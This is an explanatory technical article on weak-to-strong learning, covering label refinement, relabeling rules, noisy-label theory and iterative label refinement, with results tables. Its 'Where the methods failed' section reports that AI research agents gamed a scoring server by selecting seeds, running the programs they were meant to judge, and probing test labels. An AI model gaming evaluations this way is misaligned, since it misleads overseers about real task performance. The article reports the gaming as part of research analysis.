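| Llama 2 7B | 7.33 / 7.99 | 3.79 / 8.42 | 7.92 / 2.38 |
| Gemma 2B | 7.07 / 7.70 | 5.29 / 8.47 | 6.45 / 5.65 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.07 / 7.85 | 3.12 / 7.87 | 7.18 / 3.57 |
| Falcon 7B | 7.58 / 5.70 | 2.88 / 4.49 | 6.14 / 3.57 |

The chain taught the pirate voice but made the content much worse. Training on both answers kept most of the content but weakened the voice. Refinement did reasonably well on both voice and content. It did less well on the other test set, AlpacaEval, where its style score averaged 5.7 across the four supervisors, compared with 7.0 for the chain. Small differences in these scores mean little because there were so few questions and the judge was a language model, but the gaps in content are too large to dismiss.

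Mathematics is a harder test because the labels have to be correct, not just in the right style. Three weak models, finetuned on true solutions, labeled problems from GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). Refinement used three examples per prompt for GSM8K and two for MATH. Finetuning GPT-3.5-Turbo directly on the weak solutions never improved it and often made it much worse, while finetuning on refined solutions improved it. For GPT-4o-mini, refined solutions were better than weak ones but brought only limited gains over the unmodified model.

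Somerstep and colleagues also tried a variant that does include the question's own weak label in the prompt and asks the strong model to improve it. They tested it on short biographies of famous women in 52 male-dominated jobs, into which a language model had inserted factual errors. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 7.80 out of 10 for accuracy after finetuning on the corrupted biographies, compared with 9.03 after finetuning on the improved ones and 8.97 with no finetuning. In a separate test, finetuning on the improved biographies raised the share of the model's stories that were about women from 71% to 96%, so the model mostly learned what it was meant to learn.

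But with this variant, the student can again copy errors from the weak labels. One corrupted biography credited the engineer Judith Love Cohen with an evacuation system that saved the crew of Arctic Explorer 13, a ship the language model had made up. The "improved" version restored her profession but still included the made-up ship.

### Comparing refined answers with weak ones

Somerstep and colleagues replace every weak label with the new answer. Yang, Ma and Liu (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, generate answers in much the same way but then compare them with the weak model's answers. Their strong model, Llama2-70b, solves each training problem with four randomly chosen weak solutions in its prompt. The first stage of finetuning uses only problems on which the strong and weak models reach the same final answer. The training data can include the weak solution, the strong model's solution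 or both.

This stage selects examples and changes no final answers, but it also needs predictions that do not copy the weak labels. Agreement between the two models is evidence that an answer is right because the strong model did not train on the weak answer. This evidence is stronger on open-ended problems than on two-class ones. Suppose two models are each right 70% of the time and make independent errors. On two-class questions they agree 58% of the time, and the shared answer is right in 84% of those cases. If the answer can be any number, two independent wrong answers will rarely match, so nearly every shared answer is right. Real models' errors are correlated, so shared answers are right less often than this on both kinds of problem.

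In the second stage, Yang and colleagues pair answers in which the finetuned student is confident with contrasting answers, and train the student to prefer the confident ones. In one problem, Bob has 10 roommates and John has five more than twice as many. The weak model left out the doubling and answered 15. The student reached 25 by two different routes, and the second stage trained it to avoid the weak model's mistake.

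With Gemma-2b as supervisor, the student scored 26.99 points higher on GSM8K after the first stage than after finetuning on all the weak solutions, and the second stage added another 8.49. On the hardest MATH problems, the final student beat a copy of the strong model trained on true solutions. In a test meant to be closer to future conditions, Llama3-8b-instruct supervised Llama3-70b on the very difficult problems of OlympicArena, and the gain over finetuning on all the weak data was only 3.19 points.

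Yang and colleagues optionally repeat the first stage. In the second iteration they compare two finetuned students, one trained on the weak model's solutions and the other on the strong model's. They argue that agreement between the two should be informative because their data still comes from different sources. But both students trained on the same final answers for every problem that passed the first filter. Their predictions on those problems are in-sample, and a wrong answer that passed once will probably pass again. The second comparison is a new check only for the problems that failed the filter, since neither student trained on them. Yang and colleagues warn that repeating the stage can hurt performance if the data is poor or the model overfits.

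### Why refinement leaves some error

The 2024 theory suggests that refinement can get as close to the target as anyone likes. A later paper from partly the same group, *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, reaches a less favorable conclusion in a more general model. It makes four main assumptions:

- The questions come from the same distribution for the base model and the target model.
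- Given a concept, the base strong model already answers as the target model would. It only uses the concepts in the wrong proportions.
- Given a concept, the supervisor's answers differ from what the base model would expect of them, so the base model can't correct for the supervisor's bias.
- Nobody observes which concept produced an answer.

The test is whether a method converges on the target as the amount of data grows. Direct weak training fails it for the reason already given, since it mixes two biased sources. Refinement fails because the strong model sometimes infers the wrong concept from the weak examples. Let q(k′|x) be the right proportion of concept k′ for question x, and let P(k|x, k′) be the probability that the strong model infers concept k when the examples came from k′. These probabilities form a confusion matrix, like the table of a classifier's right and wrong guesses.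 The refined answers then use concept k in the proportion

q̂(k|x) = Σ_k′ q(k′|x) · P(k|x, k′)

Suppose the target answers are always in a pirate's voice, but the strong model infers "pirate" from the examples 90% of the time and "ordinary assistant" 10% of the time. One refined answer in ten will be in the wrong voice. Refining answers to a million questions instead of a thousand doesn't help, because the student would only learn the 90/10 mixture more precisely.

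This is compatible with the 2024 theorem, in which the error vanishes as the number of examples in each prompt grows. Here the prompt stays the same size and only the number of questions grows. Real prompts are short, and those in the mathematics experiments contain only two or three examples. The earlier theorem also assumes that the supervisor's errors don't resemble any wrong concept. If they do, a longer prompt could increase the error by adding evidence for that concept. Something like this happened with the biographies. When Somerstep and colleagues asked the strong model to infer the attitude behind the error-filled accounts of women's careers, it picked up toxic values, so they switched to correcting each biography separately.

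The later paper bounds the weight on a wrong concept for each question when labels are corrected one at a time. This weight shrinks exponentially with the squared gap between the supervisor's expected answer and the answer the base model would expect from the supervisor under the wrong concept. Refinement should therefore work well on questions where the concepts lead to clearly different answers, and badly where they lead to similar answers or where the supervisor's bias closes the gap.

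The paper also compares training GPT-3.5-Turbo on three sets of GSM8K solutions. Weak solutions taught it no mathematics, refined solutions worked better, and solutions written by GPT-4o worked best. The paper treats the GPT-4o solutions as an approximation to perfect labels, and the gap between refined and GPT-4o solutions as a sign of irreducible error. This ranking fits the theory but is weak evidence for it, because GPT-4o is a stronger model and may solve problems that GPT-3.5-Turbo can't, whereas the theory assumes that the student already has the ability and only needs to use the right concept.

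To show that the error comes from the methods and not from the data, the paper constructs a procedure that does converge. The procedure uses *deconvolution*, which separates a mixture into its components. It first fits a mixture model to the base model's answers, which recovers how the strong model answers under each concept. It then fits a second one to the supervisor's answers, which recovers the right proportions. Finally, it matches each concept in one mixture to the nearest concept in the other, and combines the strong model's answers with the supervisor's proportions. The supervisor's mistakes don't carry over to the result because the procedure uses the supervisor's answers only to identify the concepts and count how often each occurs.

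The procedure requires knowing the mathematical form of the mixture. The data must also be enough to tell the components apart, and the supervisor's version of each concept must be closer to the strong model's version of it than to any other concept. The researchers call the procedure idealized and doubt that it is practical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning, where it is hard to say what the components would be. It did work on a toy version of the persona task, where they sampled answers from the base model, sorted them into clusters, and finetuned GPT-4o-mini on the cluster most similar to the weak answers. The student learned the persona without losing accuracy. Refinement also preserved accuracy but transferred the persona only partly. A persona shows in the wording of almost every sentence, so a standard clustering algorithm can find it.

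### Matching the source to the task

For classification and preference labels, cross-labeling is the sensible default. The right label often depends on conventions that are hard to describe in a prompt, and finetuning on thousands of weak labels conveys them better than five examples in a prompt can. Splitting the data into two halves should be enough when labels are plentiful. With only a few thousand, five folds are probably worth the extra training, since halving a small dataset could noticeably weaken the student. If there isn't enough compute for even a second training run, predictions recorded during the first pass are a reasonable substitute.

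In-context refinement suits written answers where the weak labels show the desired form and the strong model can supply better content, as in the pirate task. It also suits mathematics, provided that the final answers are compared as Yang and colleagues do, because the strong model can already recognize a correct solution and the examples mainly show the format. The plain base model is enough when an instruction can fully specify the task, and using it avoids the risk that errors in the examples will make its answers worse.

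Cross-labeling works against scattered mistakes, because a student is unlikely to repeat them on examples it hasn't seen. If the supervisor makes consistent mistakes, finetuned students may learn the pattern however the data is split. A model that has seen few or no weak labels is more likely to disagree with those mistakes, but also with conventions the supervisor applied correctly, so its disagreements need closer checking before any labels are changed.

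## Choosing which labels to change and what to put in their place

A relabeling rule takes a weak label and a student prediction and returns the label for the next training run. It specifies how strongly the two must disagree before the label changes, and whether the new label is a class or a probability. Bayes's rule determines both, but it requires the supervisor's error rates and trustworthy probabilities from the student. Most other rules drop one of these two requirements.

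### The Bayesian rule

For an input x with weak label w, the probability that the true class is y is

P(y | w, x) ∝ P(w | y) · P(y | x)

P(y | x) is the *prior*, the student's probability for class y without the weak label. P(w | y) is how often the supervisor gives the label w to examples whose true class is y. Multiplying the two for each class and rescaling the products to sum to 1 gives the *posterior*.

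Suppose the weak label is A, and the supervisor says A on 80% of the examples that are really A and on 30% of those that are really B. If the student's prior for A is 0.1, the posterior for A is

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.35 = 0.23

so B is more likely and the label should change. With a prior of 0.3, the posterior is 0.24 / 0.45 = 0.53, and the label should stay, even though the student on its own favors B. The break-even prior is 0.3 / (0.8 + 0.3) = 0.27.

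The same supervisor labels 20% of the A examples and 70% of the B examples as B, so a weak label of B should change to A only if the student gives A a probability above 0.7 / (0.2 + 0.7) = 0.78. This threshold is higher than the 0.73 for changing an A to a B because this supervisor's B labels are stronger evidence than its A labels.

A small sample with true labels is enough to estimate the supervisor's rates. With 100 examples of each class, each rate has a standard error of 4 or 5 percentage points, which puts the break-even prior between about 0.24 and 0.31. The label with a prior of 0.1 should clearly change. The label with a prior of 0.3 is about as likely to be right as wrong, so making the wrong choice there does little harm.

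The rule assumes that the prior comes from a held-out prediction. Otherwise, the weak label counts twice, once through the student and once through the rule. The rule also assumes that the supervisor is equally reliable on all examples of a class, which is rarely true. If the supervisor is right on 95% of easy questions and 55% of hard ones, using its average rates gives its labels too little weight on the easy questions and too much on the hard ones.

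### Thresholds, caps and calibration

A fixed threshold changes a label whenever the student gives another class a probability of, say, 0.9, regardless of the supervisor's error rates. This does not guarantee that nine changes in ten will be right, because the weak label is evidence against the change and the threshold leaves it out. In the worked example, with a prior of 0.9 for B and a weak label of A, the probability of B is only 0.77. For nine changes in ten to be right in that case, the student would need to give B a probability of 0.96.

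Even that figure assumes the student is *calibrated*, meaning that it is right on 90% of the examples where it gives its answer a probability of 0.9. Finetuning on weak labels can worsen calibration in two opposite ways.

One is that the student learns the supervisor's error rates along with the task. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Error-Bounded Correction of Noisy Labels*, start from the fact that a classifier trained on noisy labels estimates the probability of the noisy label, not of the true one. With the rates above,

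P(weak label is A | x) = 0.3 + 0.5 · P(A | x)

A student that predicted the weak labels perfectly would therefore always give A a probability between 0.3 and 0.8, so with a threshold of 0.9 relabeling would change nothing. Its probabilities would also be wrong as priors. An example that is A with probability 0.1 would get 0.35, and using 0.35 as the prior in Bayes's rule gives a posterior of 0.59, which keeps a label of A that should change. Subtracting 0.3 from the student's probability and dividing the result by 0.5 before applying the threshold or Bayes's rule corrects both problems.

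The other is overconfidence. Repeated training on hard labels rewards probabilities closer to 0 or 1. Suppose finetuning doubles the student's log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). A probability of 0.75 becomes 0.9, so a threshold of 0.9 now admits disagreements where the student is right only 75% of the time. In the Bayesian example, the prior falls from 0.3 to 0.16 and the posterior from 0.53 to 0.33, so the rule changes a label it should have kept.

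Comparing the student's probabilities with held-out weak labels only partly reveals either problem, because the comparison tests how well the student predicts the supervisor. Testing how well the student predicts the truth requires knowing the supervisor's error rates or having some true labels.

A cap is less sensitive to calibration. It ranks the disagreements by the student's confidence and changes a fixed share of the dataset each round, such as the top 5%. (Iterative label refinement also limits changes per round.) Doubling all the log-odds doesn't change the ranking, so the same labels change. But a cap fixes the number of changes regardless of how many labels are wrong. If only 2% of the labels in a two-class dataset are wrong, a 5% cap that always fills its quota makes at least three correct labels wrong for every two it corrects.

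A reasonable compromise is to limit how many labels change and also set a minimum confidence below which none do. Checking is most useful for labels where the student disagrees with the weak label and its confidence is just above that cutoff. If the student is right in clearly more than half of these cases, the cutoff can be lowered. Lang and colleagues use a separate classifier, which avoids relying on the student's own probabilities.

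### Correction rules with guarantees

Research on noisy labels had produced rules of this kind, with proofs, before weak-to-strong learning had a name. Zheng and colleagues compare the classifier's probability for the given label with its probability for its own top class, and change the label if

P(given label | x) / P(top class | x) < δ

The ratio test differs most from a fixed threshold when there are many classes. If the student gives its top class 0.40 and the weak label's class 0.10, a threshold of 0.9 keeps the weak label, while a ratio test with δ = 0.5 changes it. Zheng and colleagues set δ slightly below 1, which replaces nearly every label that the classifier disagrees with.

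Their guarantee assumes that the chance of a flip depends only on the true class, and that few examples lie near the boundary between classes. With two classes, a label is then unlikely to be right if the classifier gives it a probability below

(1 − |difference between the two flip rates|) / 2

This cutoff is 0.5 when the flip rates are equal, however noisy the labels are, and 0.45 for the supervisor in the worked example. The upper bound on the chance of an exception grows with ε, the largest gap between the classifier's scores and the true frequencies of the noisy labels. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Zheng and colleagues estimated that this growth is almost linear, so doubling ε would roughly double the bound. Because a larger ε raises the bound, they added a training term that keeps the network close to an earlier checkpoint, from before it began to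 fit the noise.

The cutoff can ignore the weak label as evidence because the theorem assumes the classifier's scores are nearly exact. If a student gives a score of 0.7 because it hasn't learned the answer, the weak label still provides some evidence.

A year later, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Feature-Dependent Label Noise*, dropped the assumption that flips depend only on the class. Their *progressive correction* starts with a high threshold and changes only the labels that clear it. It keeps retraining and correcting until no label changes, then lowers the threshold a little and continues. The noise can take any form near the class boundary. Away from it, for an example whose true probability of belonging to its class is η, the flip rate must be at most

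c₁(1 − η)^(1 + c₂)

for some positive constants c₁ and c₂, so errors become rare as examples become clear-cut. Under this condition and some regularity assumptions, the final classifier agrees with the best possible one on all but a small share of inputs, and that share is proportional to the model's own approximation error. The proof covers unlimited data only.

Both rules raised test accuracy on images. With 40% of CIFAR-10 labels flipped at random, the ratio rule raised it from 83.1% to 88.7%. When the errors were concentrated on ambiguous images, progressive correction raised it from 78.1% to 82.8% with 35% of the labels wrong, but only from 42.0% to 42.7% with 70% wrong. On Clothing1M, a million shopping photographs with naturally occurring label errors, ordinary training reached 68.9%, the ratio rule 71.7% and progressive correction 74.0%.

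Neither guarantee covers the systematic errors that matter most with a weak supervisor. Suppose a supervisor marks every answer with a double negative as incorrect. Its mistakes depend on the input, which violates the ratio rule's assumption. Progressive correction needs the flip rate to fall on clear-cut answers, but many of the mislabeled answers are clear-cut to anyone who can parse the sentence. Both rules also start from a student that may have learned the same mistake.

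### Hard labels, blends and posteriors

The simplest replacement label is the student's top class. *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy* (Das, Dhillon and colleagues, 2024) proves that this can help even when it replaces every label. The proof covers a linear classifier with two separable classes and randomly flipped labels, and it requires a flip rate close to one half and a dataset that is neither too small nor too large. The benefit grows with the noise and with the distance between the classes. In one simulation, retraining raised accuracy from 89% to 97.67% when the classes were far apart and had no effect when they were close.

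For practical use, though, Das and colleagues recommend keeping only the examples where the prediction matches the given label. In the 1,000-example table used for the break-even rule, this would leave 850 examples with 82.4% of the labels right, compared with 80% of all 1,000 after changing every disputed label. Keeping only the matching examples improved accuracy by 6.4% on CIFAR-100, a 100-class version of CIFAR-10, and by 11.7% on a set of news articles, and it did better than selecting examples by confidence. But the label errors in those tests were random noise that the experimenters had added to protect the labels' privacy. A supervisor's systematic errors would pass the filter whenever the student shared them, as it often does.

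A hard replacement also discards uncertainty. In the worked example, A still has a 23% chance of being right, but the new label assigns all the probability to B.

Blending keeps part of the old label. In the mixture of Reed and colleagues, a hard label with a weight above 0.5 always keeps the larger share, so blending can soften a wrong label but cannot change which class it favors.

In *Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels* (Lin, Liu and Zhou, 2026), a small correction network proposes a new label at each round from the noisy label and the classifier's internal features. The label for the next round is a weighted average of the original noisy label and every proposal so far, with the weights chosen using true labels. Lin and colleagues prove that with the best weights, the average has an expected loss no higher than that of any component,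 including the original label, and that further rounds never raise it. This holds because all the weight can always go to the best component.

In practice, Lin and colleagues choose the weights on a small clean set, so the guarantee holds only as far as that set represents the rest of the data. Their main experiments used 5,000 clean images alongside 45,000 noisy ones. They fairly criticize threshold rules as heuristics that can let errors build up over rounds, but their own method needs true labels, which weak-to-strong learning is supposed to do without. Their method would suit a project that can have experts check a few thousand examples.

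The case for storing the posterior itself comes from Javanmard, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Boost via Optimal Retraining*. They asked which function of the given label and the model's prediction makes the best target for retraining. For two classes, written as +1 and −1, with random flips at rate p, the answer is 2q − 1, where q is the posterior probability of the positive class:

log[q / (1 − q)] = ŷ · log[(1 − p)/p] + k·s + log(π₊/π₋)

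Here ŷ is the given label, s is the model's raw score, k is a factor that converts the score to log-odds, and π₊ and π₋ are the shares of the two classes. The given label, the prediction and the class shares each add a term, and no single term automatically overrides the others.

This target removes the need to decide separately which labels to change. A posterior of 0.23 becomes −0.54, which pushes the model fairly strongly toward the other class, while a posterior of 0.53 becomes 0.06, so the example almost drops out of training. Replacing every label and keeping only the agreements are cruder functions of the same inputs. The derivation assumes a linear model and a procedure with correction terms that cancel the effect of reusing the same data in each round. Held-out predictions have a similar effect in practice. A version for training a linear layer on top of a pretrained model beat the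 simpler retraining schemes when label noise was high.

If the supervisor's error rates are known even roughly, the posterior is the better label to store, because it uses all the evidence and an error in one rate shifts the targets only slightly. Without usable rates, capped hard replacement is easier to inspect, because a person can check each changed label.

### Balancing changes across classes

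A single threshold or cap can result in most labels being changed in the same direction. If the student is more confident about B than about A, the top 5% of disagreements will mostly be changes from A to B, whether or not the errors are mostly A labels that should be B.

One response is to rank the proposed changes in each direction separately and accept equal numbers from both. This keeps the supervisor's class shares, even if they are wrong. On 1,000 examples, half of each class, the supervisor from the worked example labels 400 of the A's and 150 of the B's as A, so the dataset has 550 A labels instead of 500. A perfect correction would change 150 labels from A to B and 100 from B to A, but equal quotas would leave 550 A labels.

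If a checked sample or the design of the dataset reveals the true class shares, it is better to choose quotas that make the corrected dataset match them. The term log(π₊/π₋) in the formula of Javanmard and colleagues accounts for these shares. When the shares are unknown, the precision of the changes in each direction matters more than having equal numbers of them. In the movie-review example, changes to positive were right far more often than changes to negative, so forcing equal numbers would have meant accepting many bad changes.

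If the two responses in a preference pair appear in random order, the first should be the better one half the time, so label changes that mostly favor one position suggest a bias toward it. Querying the student in both orders and averaging the results removes much of this bias. For example, a student might give response A a 0.9 probability of being better when A comes first, but only 0.3 when A comes second. The average is 0.6, so a disagreement that looked confident in one order falls well below the threshold for changing the label.

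### Anthropic's automated search for methods

Posterior labels need the supervisor's error rates, and one way to get them without true labels came from the AI agents in the study by Wen and colleagues, which Anthropic published in April 2026. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with four billion. There were three two-class testbeds, each with a second test set that differed from the training data:

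| Testbed | Training and first test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Which chat response is better | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
| Whether a math answer is right | DAPO-Math-17K | AIME competition problems, 2024 and 2025 |
| Whether a program is right | Easier problems from TACO | Harder problems from TACO |

The researchers' own best PGR on the chat data, 0.23, came from tuning four methods: training on all the weak labels, training on only the confident ones, drawing labels from the strong model without supervision, and training the strong model to write critiques that help the supervisor. The nine agents that reached 0.97 were copies of Claude Opus 4.6, and their search took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000. The agents shared findings and code, and a server that held the true labels scored their predictions. They did best when each started from a different,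 vaguely worded direction. When they chose their own directions, they settled on a few ideas, such as self-training. They then reached only about three times the human score, according to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods. The 0.97 method is not among them.

| Method | What happens to the weak labels | PGR |
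|---|---|---|
| CCS + Evolution Strategy | Stay, but disputed examples count for much less | 0.93 |
| EM Posterior | Give way to posterior probabilities | 0.78 |
| Overlap Density | Stay, on a class-balanced half of the examples | 0.75 |
| MDL Curriculum | Stay, with the supervisor's most confident half first | 0.68 |
| Epiplexity | Give way to held-out student predictions, softened where the student learns little | 0.62 |

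Wen and colleagues remark that modeling the posterior may sound elegant but still perform worse than simple self-distillation, in which a model trains on its own soft predictions.

### How the EM posterior method works

The name refers to *expectation-maximization*, a standard procedure for models with unobserved quantities. It alternates between estimating those quantities, here the true labels, and refitting the model to the estimates. The method has six steps:

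1. Ask the base model, before any finetuning, which response is better. Use several prompt templates and both orders of the responses. Three templates and two orders give six *margins*, each equal to log P(A) − log P(B).
2. Describe each example by four features: the supervisor's confidence, the average margin, how much the margins vary, and whether they point the same way as the weak label.
3. Fit a noise model with two rates for each example, t(x), the chance that the supervisor says A when A is right, and f(x), the chance that it says A when B is right. Both are logistic functions of the features. The fit maximizes the probability of the weak labels actually observed, so it needs no true ones.
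4. Combine these rates with the prior from the margins by Bayes's rule, then sharpen the confident posteriors and flatten the uncertain ones.
5. Finetune the student on the posteriors.
6. Refit the noise model with the student's predictions among the features and recompute the posteriors. Repeat steps 5 and 6 once, for two rounds in all.

The finished student answers test questions by itself, without the noise model.

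Step 3 lets the supervisor's reliability vary across examples, which a single pair of error rates cannot do. Where the supervisor is unreliable, the posterior relies more on the strong model's prediction. However, one of the features is whether the margins agree with the weak label, so the noise model predicts that label partly from itself. The fitted rates are therefore not strictly error rates, and the result is closer to a learned weighting of the supervisor and the strong model. Step 6 of the pseudocode also has no held-out split, so the student's predictions there may reproduce the posteriors it was just trained on.

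Fitting error rates without true labels works only if the priors are informative. Writing π for the prior on A, the supervisor should say A with probability

t·π + f·(1 − π)

Suppose π is 0.5 for every example and the supervisor says A 55% of the time. Rates of 0.8 and 0.3 would explain this, as would rates of 0.7 and 0.4, but the break-even prior would be 0.27 with the first pair and 0.36 with the second. Examples with a prior of 0.9 can distinguish the two pairs, because the supervisor should say A on 75% of them under the first and 67% under the second. The estimate therefore depends on the base model being right when it is confident. If it is confidently wrong about some kind of question, the fit treats the disagreement as supervisor error and relabels accordingly.

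### Where the methods failed

Some of the high scores in the study came from exploiting the test. Agents tried many random seeds, kept the model that scored best on the server, and used it to train the next generation. On math, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the supervisor. Others ran the programs they were meant to judge, or worked out individual test labels by submitting both possible answers and seeing which raised the score. Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified such entries. Milder selection among legitimate runs is harder to rule out, and Wen and colleagues conclude that new methods need testing on datasets the agents have never used.

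They did this with two of the ideas, allowing new settings but no changes to the method. The best idea reached a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code. The other reached 0.75 on math but made the student worse on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's untrained predictions, which were much weaker on code than on math. Wen and colleagues don't name this second idea, but EM Posterior would fit the description, since its first priors are such predictions. A later study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), had more success with transfer to larger models, but its agents worked on faults such as deception and sycophancy, not on label correction.

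The trial on Claude Sonnet 4 used EM Posterior on a chat-helpfulness dataset and produced a half-point gain, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues attribute the small gain to the base model's weak preference margins. Anthropic's summary describes the method as the agents' most effective one, but the technical report identifies it as the EM approach.

The Bayesian rule shows why weak margins would leave so little to gain. With the error rates of the worked example, a label of A changes only if the prior for A is below 0.27, and a label of B changes only if that prior is above 0.78. If every prior for A lies between 0.4 and 0.6, no label changes class. The A labels become probabilities of A between 0.64 and 0.80, so the student trains on softened versions of the supervisor's labels.

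Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to elicit the model's knowledge. They asked only for a single-token choice between A and B, with no reasoning beforehand, and did not compare the probabilities of longer continuations. Their explanation is plausible but untested. It still suggests a low-compute check before any finetuning, which is to compute the priors, apply the break-even points, and count how many labels would change. If almost none would, the effort should go into getting better predictions from the base model, because changing the threshold or noise model cannot supply the missing evidence.

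## Repeating the correction over several rounds

After one round of relabeling, the next student learns from better labels and may notice errors that the first student missed. In the 1,000-example table, changing every disputed label raised label accuracy from 75% to 80%. Suppose that each further point of label accuracy makes the student's held-out predictions k points more accurate, with k below 1. If every round changes all the disputed labels, the total gain approaches

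5 / (1 − k) points

With k = 0.5, the second round adds 2.5 points, the third adds 1.25, and label accuracy levels off at 85%. With k = 0, the retrained student predicts the same labels as before, so the second round adds nothing. If the predictions come from a base model without finetuning, k is 0 because changing the labels can't affect them.

In practice k probably falls from round to round. After the first round in this example, 200 labels are wrong: the 150 errors that the student and supervisor shared, and 50 labels that were correct until relabeling changed them. All 200 match the student's own predictions, so the next student will answer these questions differently only if the better labels on other questions lead it to.

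### Restarting or continuing

The basic loop retrains a fresh copy of the base model in every round, so only the changed dataset carries over. Continuing from the last checkpoint takes less compute, but that checkpoint has already fitted the old labels, so further training has to undo the old answer as well as teach the new one. Its predictions on any example it trained on in an earlier round are also no longer held out.

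*On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) carries the weights over between rounds, but its model writes its own training problems and has no weak supervisor. Each round uses new problems and removes any that duplicate earlier ones. The teacher is a running average of the student's weights, so only improvements that last over many batches affect the next round. Keeping the weights makes sense there because the model has no old wrong labels to unlearn for the new problems. Relabeling trains on the same questions every round, so restarting is safer.

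Even with restarting, the predictions are not fully held out. Suppose a copy trained on half A relabels some of half B. In the next round, a copy trained on half B proposes labels for half A, and those proposals depend partly on half A's old labels. Limiting the number of changes per round keeps this leak small.

### Iterative label refinement

The best-documented multi-round method is iterative label refinement (ILR), which Ye and colleagues designed for written answers. Each round has four steps:

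1. Cross-label the dataset, so that each half gets new answers from a copy of the base model finetuned on the other half.
2. Show the weak supervisor the stored answer and the new one, and ask which is better.
3. Replace the stored answer where the supervisor prefers the new one, up to 15% of the dataset. If it prefers more new answers than that, use the ones it is most confident about.
4. Finetune the base model on the whole changed dataset.

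The model from step 4 does not supply the next round's proposals, so it needs to be trained only after the last round. Six rounds then take about as much training as seven full runs, instead of twelve.

Ye and colleagues tested ILR in four settings:

| Task | Supervisor | Student |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | Gemma 2B | Mistral 7B |
| GSM8K | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 70B |
| BIRD (writing database queries) | Gemma 2B | Llama 3 70B |
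| SaferPaca (following instructions, refusing unsafe ones) | Gemma 2B | Mistral 7B |

In each setting, the supervisor trained on true answers to half of the questions and then wrote answers to the other half. A second copy of the same small model was the judge in step 2. It had learned to pick true answers over worse ones written by earlier checkpoints of the supervisor. The judge compared only answers that differed in substance, such as two math solutions with different final numbers.

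The main rival was *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. DPO also used the judge's comparisons, but it continued from the finetuned student and left the dataset alone. ILR beat DPO in all four settings, and DPO brought little or no gain over naive finetuning. For GSM8K with the 2B supervisor and 7B student, the accuracies by round were:

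| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILR | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |
| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| DPO with pairs from cross-labeling copies | 36.2% | 35.6% | 34.6% | 33.4% |
| DPO comparing new answers with weak ones | 36.3% | 36.2% | 35.4% | 34.8% |

ILR's drop in the fourth round is too small to mean much, because with about 3,000 test questions the standard error of each accuracy is roughly 0.9 points. The gap of almost 4 points between ILR and DPO in that round is more convincing. The results for the other three settings are in charts whose vertical axes span about 6 to 8 points, so the gains there were at most roughly that large.

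Ye and colleagues attribute DPO's failure to *overoptimization*, in which a model scores better with a flawed judge but gets worse at the task. DPO guards against this by penalizing the model for moving away from its starting point. A weak penalty worked best with a perfect judge, but only a strong one avoided harm with the unreliable judge. The strong penalty also prevented the large changes needed to remove errors learned from the weak answers. ILR moved the model much further from its starting point, even in one round.

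The last two rows of the table show results for DPO combined with parts of ILR. These parts helped slightly at first, but accuracy still fell with every round. Three versions of DPO designed for noisy preferences reached at most 35.3% accuracy in round 4. This suggests that ILR's advantage comes from editing the data and retraining. The results don't show how much of the advantage comes from restarting, because Ye and colleagues did not try a version of ILR that continues from the last checkpoint.

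### The effect of the cap

In the same GSM8K setting, Ye and colleagues compared caps of 5%, 15%, 20% and 30% of the dataset per round. A cap of 5% was too low to improve the labels much. Label accuracy ended up similar under the three higher caps, but the student's accuracy was less stable with the larger ones. Based on this experiment, they used 15% in all four settings.

Six rounds with a 15% cap can change up to 90% of the labels, but label accuracy in this experiment rose only from about 34% to at most about 41% (read from a chart). Either the judge accepted far fewer answers than the cap allowed, or many changes replaced one wrong answer with another. The second is likely on open-ended problems, which have many possible wrong answers. Such changes don't lower label accuracy, but they count toward the cap.

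When Ye and colleagues replaced the unreliable judge with a perfect one, the labels became about as accurate as the predictions of a student trained on true answers, or better. The proposals already included enough right answers, so most of the room for improvement in this setting was in judging them.

### Replacing labels without the supervisor

In the key ablation, Ye and colleagues skipped the supervisor's comparison and replaced a fixed share of the original labels with the student's proposals each round. Performance fell in all four settings. On SaferPaca, the student's win rate against reference answers dropped to about 54%, lower than any ILR or DPO result on that task.

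This is surprising, because a finetuned student is usually more accurate than its weak labels on new questions. Ye and colleagues suggest the cause could be *model collapse*, the decline other researchers have seen in generative models trained on their own unselected output.

A simpler explanation may account for part of it. The proposals come from copies trained on only half the data, so they may be no more accurate than the labels they replace. In the smaller GSM8K setting, even the student trained on all the data scored only about one or two points above the labels. This would explain less for the 70-billion-parameter students if, as seems likely, they outperformed their supervisors by more.

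The ablation removed both the supervisor and every form of selection. It is strong evidence against replacing labels indiscriminately, but it did not test a rule that changes a label only when the student confidently predicts a different one.

### How accurate the judge has to be

Ye and colleagues argue that the labels will improve as long as the judge picks the better answer more than half the time. This is true only if the student proposes at least as many corrections as mistakes.

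Let N₁ be the number of proposals that would fix a wrong label, N₂ the number that would break a right one, and r the judge's accuracy on both kinds. The judge accepts rN₁ of the good proposals and (1 − r)N₂ of the bad ones. The expected change in the number of correct labels is

rN₁ − (1 − r)N₂

which is positive only if

r / (1 − r) > N₂ / N₁

With N₁ = 100, N₂ = 150 and r = 0.55, the judge accepts 55 corrections and 67.5 mistakes on average, so the dataset loses a net 12.5 correct labels. The judge would have to be right 60% of the time to break even.

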